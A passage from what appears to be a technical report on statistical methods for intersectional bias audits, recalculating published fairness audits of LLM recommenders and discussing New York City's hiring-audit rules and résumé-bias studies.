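Herlihy and colleagues also test whether adding interaction terms improves the fit. In simulated data, the test detected a real interaction between age and race (p = 0.002). But it also gave a significant result (p < 0.001) in data where the outcome depended only on the number of diagnoses, so a significant interaction still needs checking.

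A multilevel approach called MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy) separates additive effects from interactions more directly. For user $i$ in intersectional group $j$, the model is:

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \text{sex effect} + \text{age effect} + u_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $u_j$ is what the group's separate attributes don't explain, and $e_{ij}$ is the variation between users within the group. The analyst fits the model without the sex and age effects, then with them. The drop in the variance of $u_j$ shows how much of the difference between groups is additive.

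In the invented six-group audit from the discussion of corrected variance, the corrected variance between groups is 0.0025, or 4% of the total variation between users. By a hand calculation, 0.00125 remains after accounting for sex and age, so about half of the variance between groups is additive. Adult women score 0.59 against a prediction of 0.54, and shrinkage reduces their estimate to 0.56. The evidence for an interaction is weak (p = 0.23).

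*Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (2024) reviews simulation studies of MAIHDA. In one, MAIHDA gave fewer false positives than a regression with a separate term for every interaction. In another, some methods matched its accuracy under certain conditions, but none beat it. These results favour MAIHDA when there are many groups, but an audit with only six groups gives it little to learn from. None of the reviewed simulations used lists from an LLM recommender.

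Choosing between these models is still an open problem. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that AI evaluators have used cross-validation to tune a chosen method but not to choose among methods. It borrows from small area estimation, a branch of statistics that produces figures for districts with few survey respondents, and scores competing estimates on data the models haven't seen. For now, an auditor can fit two or three models and report whether the worst-served group stays the same across them.

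### Minimum group sizes and New York's rule

Many auditors leave out groups below a certain size. This removes unstable figures and can protect privacy, since a published average for two people may reveal information about each of them. But it also excludes some of the people the audit was meant to protect. If an audit divides 150 users evenly into six intersectional groups, a minimum of 30 users per group would exclude all six. Lum and colleagues warn that such rules can further marginalise already marginalised groups.

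New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools under rules that took effect on July 5, 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. As of November 2025, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* of the Rules of the City of New York requires the auditor to report results at least by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

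The auditor may omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still include the reason for the omission, the number of applicants and the category's selection or scoring rate, so a reader can often calculate the missing ratio.

The city's own example covers 2,571 applicants, which puts the threshold at 51 people. Three combined groups fall below it, including 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected seven. Their impact ratio of 0.789 is the only one below 0.8 in the table, and an auditor could omit it under the rule. But if the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The Wilson interval for their selection rate runs from 22% to 64%, and the most selected group's rate of 52% is well within it.

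A percentage is also the wrong kind of threshold for this problem. In the city's second example, a group of four makes up 2.4% of the 168 applicants, so the auditor can't omit its ratio. In a dataset of 100,000, an auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,999, even though that is large enough for a precise estimate.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for an auditing company, recommend removing the 2% rule. Their table of the city's population lists 16 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. Eight of these fall below 2%, and together they contain about 346,000 people. Their claim that the law systematically excludes such groups is too strong, because omitting a group's impact ratio is optional and its selection rate must still appear. Auditors often do omit the ratio, though. In *Auditing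 the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found that the rule frequently left Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants without an impact ratio.

Combined categories did reveal problems. Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, and that all of these ratios came from breakdowns by race or by race and sex together. Some of this is expected by chance, because those breakdowns have more groups, and the groups are smaller.

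Missing data can matter even more than the threshold. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. If $x$ applicants are unknown and all of them might belong to one group, that group's selection rate lies between these limits:

$$\frac{\text{selected}}{\text{applicants} + x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\text{selected} + x}{\text{applicants} + x}$$

The city's first example mentions 250 people of unknown sex or race. For the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, the limits are 3% and 96%. Gerchick and colleagues accept that such an extreme case is unlikely, but it shows that a small group's published ratio may mean little.

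The law's effect also depends on enforcement, which the New York State Comptroller called "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

For a recommender audit, it is better to publish every group's size, average and interval unless privacy prevents it. The auditor can exclude groups with very wide intervals from SNSR and from any ranking, and list their results as inconclusive.

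### Whether shrinkage hides harm

Auditors examine combined groups to find any that the model treats unusually badly, but shrinkage makes unusual groups look more ordinary. For the eight teenage women who averaged 0.30, the interval from their own scores excluded the predicted 0.48, but the interval after shrinkage included it. In the speech recognition data, structured regression likewise pulled the estimated error rate for Black men, the worst-served group, towards the average.

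Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average across groups, since the lowest of several noisy averages is probably too low, but it may make the estimate for the group that matters less accurate. In the example with $\tau$ = 0.05, it does so whenever the group's true average is more than about 0.11 from its prediction. If departures from the predictions follow a normal distribution, as the formula assumes, this applies to only about one group in 40, but an audit exists largely to find that group. And if a model has a strong stereotype about teenage women, their departure may not resemble those of the other groups at all.

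The objection is therefore a good reason not to publish shrunken estimates alone. The auditor should report the observed average beside the shrunken one and treat a large difference as a reason to find more users. If the prediction of 0.48 is well measured, a fresh sample of about 49 teenage women would have 80% power to detect a shortfall of 0.10. Because the test would cover one group chosen in advance, it would need neither shrinkage nor a correction for multiple comparisons.

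## Two published audits, recalculated

Few audits of LLM recommenders publish enough figures for a reader to check whether a larger gap for combined groups comes from the model. CFaiRLLM does, because its appendix gives averages for its film users under several prompts and groupings. The audit by Rampisela and colleagues does too, because it reports a statistic that accounts for the number and size of the groups. The recalculations below are original to this report. They show what the data can't establish, but they don't show that the models were unbiased.

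### The size of CFaiRLLM's groups

Deldjoo and Di Noia don't state how many of their 150 film users belong to each combination of sex and age. A reader can work out the group sizes from the average preference match scores, which count only titles in a user's held-out history. The version based on PRAG, the ranking measure, is the most useful because nearly every user scores 0 on it, so a group's average is often the combined score of one or two people divided by the size of the group.

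| Group | Published averages | As fractions | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male teens | 0.0500, 0.1000 | 1/20, 2/20 | 20 |
| Young men | 0.0175, 0.0351 | 1/57, 2/57 | 57 |
| Adult men | 0.0312, 0.0625 | 1/32, 2/32 | 32 |
| Female teens | 0.1429 | 1/7 | 7 |
| Young women | 0.0385 | 1/26 | 26 |
| Adult women | 0 throughout | none | 8, by subtraction |

A single fraction is weak evidence of a group's size, since 0.1429 is also 2/14. But the first five sizes add up to 142, which leaves eight adult women, and their average of 0.0125 on the Jaccard version is exactly 0.1/8. The sizes also fit the averages for larger groups. They add up to 27 teens, 83 young users and 40 adults, whose averages in the appendix include 0.0741 (2/27), 0.0120 (1/83) and 0.0250 (1/40). The averages for the 109 men and 41 women include 0.0367 (4/109) and 0.0244 (1/41).

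The best check is to rebuild a published average from its parts. With top-rated profiles and only sex in the prompt, the three groups of men average 0.0846, 0.0521 and 0.0863 on the Jaccard version. Weighted by size, these give:

$$\frac{20(0.0846) + 57(0.0521) + 32(0.0863)}{109} = 0.0681$$

The published average for men is 0.0681. The same calculation for women gives 0.0529, which also matches.

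One person can decide the result in a group of seven. Under random sampling, the PRAG version of preference match for female teens is 0 when the prompt states only sex, 0.1429 (1/7) when it states only age, and 0 when it states both. A change in one girl's lists is enough to explain this. It would also explain the entire six-group SNSR for the age-only prompt, which is 0.1429 because three other groups scored 0.

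### Separating the prompt from the grouping in CFaiRLLM

The appendix also makes it possible to fill in the grid that separates what the prompt states from how the auditor groups the users. These are the SNSR values for preference match, based on Jaccard similarity, with top-rated profiles:

| The prompt states | Two groups (sex) | Three groups (age) | Six groups (sex and age) |
|---|---|---|---|
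| Sex | 0.0152 | 0.0314 | 0.0738 |
| Age | 0.0091 | 0.0437 | 0.0875 |
| Sex and age | 0.0082 | 0.0438 | 0.0938 |

Deldjoo and Di Noia compare SNSR values of 0.0152 for sex and 0.0437 for age with 0.0938 for the combination. The rise from sex alone to the combination is 0.0786. If the prompt still states only sex and the auditor regroups the same lists by sex and age, SNSR is 0.0738, so regrouping accounts for 0.0586 of the rise and the longer prompt for the other 0.0200. Regrouping has an even larger effect if the prompt is changed first. Adding age to the prompt lowers SNSR between the sexes from 0.0152 to 0.0082, and regrouping then raises it by 0.0856.

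The next table repeats the calculation for all three sampling rules and both starting points.

| Profile | Starting from | Total rise | Due to regrouping, if done first | Due to regrouping, if done second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Sex | 0.0132 | 0.0122 | 0.0223 |
| Random | Age | 0.0297 | 0.0077 | 0.0209 |
| Top-rated | Sex | 0.0786 | 0.0586 | 0.0856 |
| Top-rated | Age | 0.0501 | 0.0438 | 0.0500 |
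| Recent | Sex | 0.0580 | 0.0474 | 0.0555 |
| Recent | Age | 0.0370 | 0.0225 | 0.0350 |

Regrouping accounts for more than half of the rise in eleven of the twelve calculations. The exception is the random sampling calculation that starts from age and regroups first, where regrouping accounts for about a quarter. That row deserves the least trust because the program may have drawn a new random history for every prompt.

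Even the part due to the prompt is small when counted in films. With top-rated profiles, adult women score 0.0125 whichever attributes the prompt states, so the bottom of the range stays the same. The top rises from 0.0863, for adult men, to 0.1063, for teenage girls, who already scored 0.0857 when the prompt stated only their sex. If the program divided by the length of the list, as the published averages suggest, the girls' increase corresponds to seven correct films that appeared in both lists instead of six. The apparent 0.0200 effect of describing users more fully therefore depends on about one film.

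Deldjoo and Di Noia suggest that a combined description leads a model to rely more on stereotypes. If so, the gap across the six groups should be widest when the prompt states both attributes. On the PRAG version of preference match, one of the audit's own measures, the gap is narrowest in that case under all three sampling rules. With top-rated profiles, the six-group SNSR is 0.1429 when the prompt states sex, 0.1833 when it states age and 0.1083 when it states both. With recent profiles, the figures are 0.1000, 0.1000 and 0.0500. These results also come from a handful of users, so they aren't evidence that fuller descriptions make a model fairer, but they do show that the stereotyping explanation isn't needed to account for the numbers.

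The ranking of the groups also changes with the type of profile. On the Jaccard version of preference match, with both attributes in the prompt, the seven girls rank first of the six groups with top-rated profiles, third with random ones and last with recent ones. Adult women rank last or second to last with all three types, but there are only eight of them.

### CFaiRLLM's list similarity compared with chance

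List similarity should be steadier because it doesn't depend on a few correct titles. The middle column shows the gap between the sexes when the prompt states both attributes, calculated by weighting the six published averages by group size.

| Profile | Sex stated, two groups | Both stated, two groups | Both stated, six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.108 |
| Top-rated | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.129 |
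| Recent | 0.042 | 0.062 | 0.144 |

Regrouping again accounts for most of the rise: about two thirds with random profiles, four fifths with recent ones, and more than all of it with top-rated ones.

Chance could produce six-group gaps of this size. With a standard deviation of 0.25 across users, six equal groups would have an expected SNSR of 0.127 even if the model treated everyone alike. CFaiRLLM's groups are very unequal, and the averages for the seven girls and the eight women are especially noisy. With the actual group sizes, the expected SNSR is about 0.165, higher than all three published values.

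The true standard deviation is unknown, so this comparison is only a guide. Chance alone would produce the published gaps on average if the standard deviation were 0.16 for random profiles, 0.20 for top-rated and 0.22 for recent. The last two values are plausible, because similarity ranges from 0.33 to 1 when five to ten of the ten titles remain. With random profiles, only about three titles remain, so the standard deviation may be nearer 0.12 and the expected gap 0.08, below the published 0.108. But even then, female teens and adult women would differ by 0.108 or more about 8% of the time by chance, and any of the fourteen other pairs could also show a gap that large.

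The audit provides even less evidence about whether sex and age interact. For list similarity, the interaction contrast between teens and adults is 0.19 with top-rated profiles and 0.04 with both random and recent profiles. For preference match, it is 0.08 with top-rated profiles, 0.03 with random and −0.06 with recent, so its direction varies. At a standard deviation of 0.25, the contrast for list similarity has a standard error of 0.15. The true interaction would have to be about 0.41 for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and few models are likely to have one that large.

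Deldjoo and Di Noia report their widest combined gaps for music but publish those results only as charts, without the averages needed to repeat the calculation. The same doubts probably apply, because the music sample also has 150 users.

### Rampisela and colleagues: larger samples and more groups

Rampisela and colleagues measured how well the recommendations matched what users later chose, instead of how much a list changed. They tested GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets and excluded minors from the film and music data.

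| | Films | Jobs | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 620 | 523 | 16,611 |
| Attributes | Sex, age, whether working | Degree, experience, field of study | Sex, age, continent |
| Intersectional groups | 12 | 36 | 29 |
| Smallest and largest group | 2 and 279 | 1 and 70 | 1 and 4,260 |
| Median group | 31 | 7 | 59 |

The job data contain neither sex nor race. A gap between users with different degrees may be a problem, but it is not the kind of discrimination that most audits look for.

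GLM-4-9B's measured fairness worsened each time the team added an attribute to the grouping, and they conclude from this that intersectionality matters. But the recommendation lists were the same throughout, so measured fairness would have worsened somewhat even if the groups were arbitrary.

Their results include a statistic that can separate real differences from this effect. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela's thesis, gives the definition, which is the standard F statistic from analysis of variance. With $k$ groups, $N$ users, $n_g$ users in group $g$, $m_g$ for the group's average, $\mu$ for the overall average and $x_{gi}$ for one user's score:

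$$F = \frac{\sum_g n_g (m_g - \mu)^2 / (k-1)}{\sum_g \sum_i (x_{gi} - m_g)^2 / (N-k)}$$

The numerator measures differences between groups and the denominator measures differences between users in the same group. If the groups don't truly differ, F is about 1 on average, however many groups there are. The team uses F as a fairness score, with lower values counting as fairer. It can also serve as a test, by comparing it with the value that chance would exceed 5% of the time. These are the published values for NDCG, the accuracy score that gives more credit for correct titles near the top:

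| Model | Attributes in prompt | Films | Jobs | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | None | 0.468 | 1.035 | 2.188 |
| GLM-4-9B | Three | 0.714 | 0.546 | 1.809 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.841 | 1.613 | 2.859 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three | 0.654 | 2.137 | 3.841 |
| Ministral-8B | None | 0.767 | 1.005 | 2.855 |
| Ministral-8B | Three | 1.278 | 0.611 | 3.382 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 1.645 | 0.908 | 2.337 |
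| Qwen2.5-7B | Three | 1.220 | 0.928 | 4.385 |
| 5% threshold | | about 1.80 | about 1.45 | about 1.48 |

None of the film results passes the threshold. GLM-4-9B, whose fairness worsened as the team added attributes, has an F of 0.468 with no attributes in the prompt, so its twelve groups differ by less than chance would usually produce. The published standard deviation of the group averages, 0.055, is also below the roughly 0.09 that noise alone would produce given the group sizes in the thesis.

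Some groups could still have received noticeably worse film recommendations without the test detecting it. With a sample of 620 in twelve groups, the test has an 80% chance of detecting differences only if a typical user's group average is at least about 0.05 from the overall average. For GLM-4-9B, that is about a fifth of the overall average of 0.231.

### Two job results that depend on one small group

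Both job results that pass the threshold come from Llama-3.1-8B, which found a correct title for very few users. With attributes in the prompt, its hit rate is 2.1% (11 of 523 users). The highest group average is 0.500, compared with an overall average of 0.012.

The published figures imply that the group averaging 0.500 has at most two members. The standard deviation across users is 0.090, so the squared differences from the overall average add up to about 4.24. An F of 2.137 means that about 0.56 of this lies between groups, and each member of the group contributes $(0.500 - 0.012)^2 = 0.24$ to that 0.56. Without this group, F would be about 1.3 or lower and would no longer pass.

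The result without attributes in the prompt is similar: its best-served group has at most three members, and leaving that group out lowers F from 1.613 to about 1.2 or less. The thesis also reports F for precision, the share of recommended titles that are correct. None of the eight job results passes on that measure, and the highest is 1.193.

### What the music results establish

All eight music results pass, and they also pass on precision. The thesis gives slightly different music figures from the paper, but they pass too. With 16,611 users, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

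They are also small. The share of the variation between users that lies between groups is:

$$\frac{(k-1)F}{(k-1)F + (N-k)}$$

For the eight music results, this is between 0.3% and 0.7%, and chance alone would give about 0.17%. After subtracting the part due to chance, the largest result implies that a typical user's group average differs from the overall average of 0.198 by about 0.024, or 12%. That difference could matter to a streaming service with millions of users. A small group could be much further from the average without affecting this figure, because the calculation weights groups by size.

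The music results do not show an interaction either. F rises if any of the 29 groups differ, even if the only difference is between continents. Testing for an interaction would require comparing each group's average with the value predicted from its sex, age and continent.

The thresholds assume that scores are normally distributed within each group and have the same variance across groups, but NDCG scores meet neither assumption. Between 62% and 74% of film users and at least 93% of job users got no correct title, so most scores are 0. The test is reasonably reliable for skewed scores in large groups, but not in groups of one or two. A permutation test on the individual scores would be more reliable. The music results are probably the least affected, although that dataset also has three single-member groups.

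### Inequality within groups

Rampisela and colleagues also report that inequality within groups always exceeded inequality between them. For GLM-4-9B on films, the Atkinson index, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.015 between the twelve groups and 0.636 across individual users. They conclude that a recommender can be fair to groups and very unfair to individuals.

The comparison shows that a group average is a poor guide to any one member's score. But most of the inequality between individual users comes from whether their lists contained a correct title. If a share $p$ of users all had the same positive score and everyone else had 0, the team's version of the index would equal $1 - p$. GLM-4-9B's hit rate on films is 37.7%, which gives 0.623, close to the published 0.636. For jobs, a hit rate of 5.4% gives 0.946, and the published figure is 0.948.

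Such a score would appear even if every user had the same probability of a hit, because hits would still vary by chance. An auditor would need several lists per user and a longer held-out history to identify the users who are persistently badly served.

### Newer audits that cross attributes

Both audits used models that are now well out of date. CFaiRLLM tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and the four open models in the other audit date from July to November 2024. Most recommendation audits from 2026 vary one attribute at a time, so they don't provide intersectional results for newer models. Rotar and colleagues tested pronouns and social roles separately. Sah and colleagues describe prompts that combine a race or gender with an occupation, but their main results cover each attribute on its own.

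The closest recent example is *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), an audit of job recommendations and salary estimates. It used 2,484 anonymised résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The twelve versions described the same career, qualifications and abilities, but differed in name, title, pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and a few descriptive phrases. Five models read all 29,808 versions, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior human resources expert. For each one, they estimated a salary, recommended ten job titles and wrote a short assessment.

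This is a crossed design, so every combination has 2,484 résumés, compared with seven girls in CFaiRLLM. Each résumé also serves as its own control, which rules out differences in work history as an explanation.

The recommended jobs differed considerably between the male and female versions, but in no very consistent direction. When GPT-4o-mini acted as the ordinary recruiter, the two versions' top five titles had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.372, which corresponds to between two and three shared titles. Most of the models ran at a temperature of 0.5 and used their own wording, so some titles would change even if the gender stayed the same. The team therefore included a small test with repeated prompts as a baseline. Overall, the team found that the job lists tilted slightly towards managerial titles for men.

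Salary estimates showed a clearer pattern, with the male version averaging 0.98% to 2.82% higher for all five models in both roles. The male version was also higher within each of the six racial groups. Differences by race were less consistent across models. Because the gender gap had the same direction in every racial group, there was no crossover, in which being male helps in one group and hurts in another. The gap could still be larger in some groups, but checking that would require comparing the gaps directly.

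Part of the salary gap comes from the descriptions. A female version might use "understanding" and "people manager" where the male version uses "technical" and "technical lead". Keita and colleagues separated the effect of these descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns by swapping them on 300 résumés, using White and Black versions. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in four of the eight, and where this effect was statistically detectable, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap.

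The race comparisons have a different weakness. In a check on 504 versions, four models read the full profile and identified the intended race at least 98.5% of the time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions. They identified Native American versions 48% of the time and White versions only 8%, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. A comparison between Black and White candidates is therefore closer to one between Black candidates and candidates of unstated race. The affiliations line also differs by group, so its content could affect a recommendation for reasons other than race.

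*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) covers newer models but tests résumé screening instead of recommendation. It scored 24,024 pairs of applications per model for race and 48,048 for gender, across models from GPT-3.5 to the frontier models of mid-2026. Models that favoured Black-coded names also tended to favour female-coded ones, and the only model that favoured White-coded names also favoured male-coded ones. This correlation between models doesn't show whether any one model treats Black women differently from what its separate responses to race and gender would predict.
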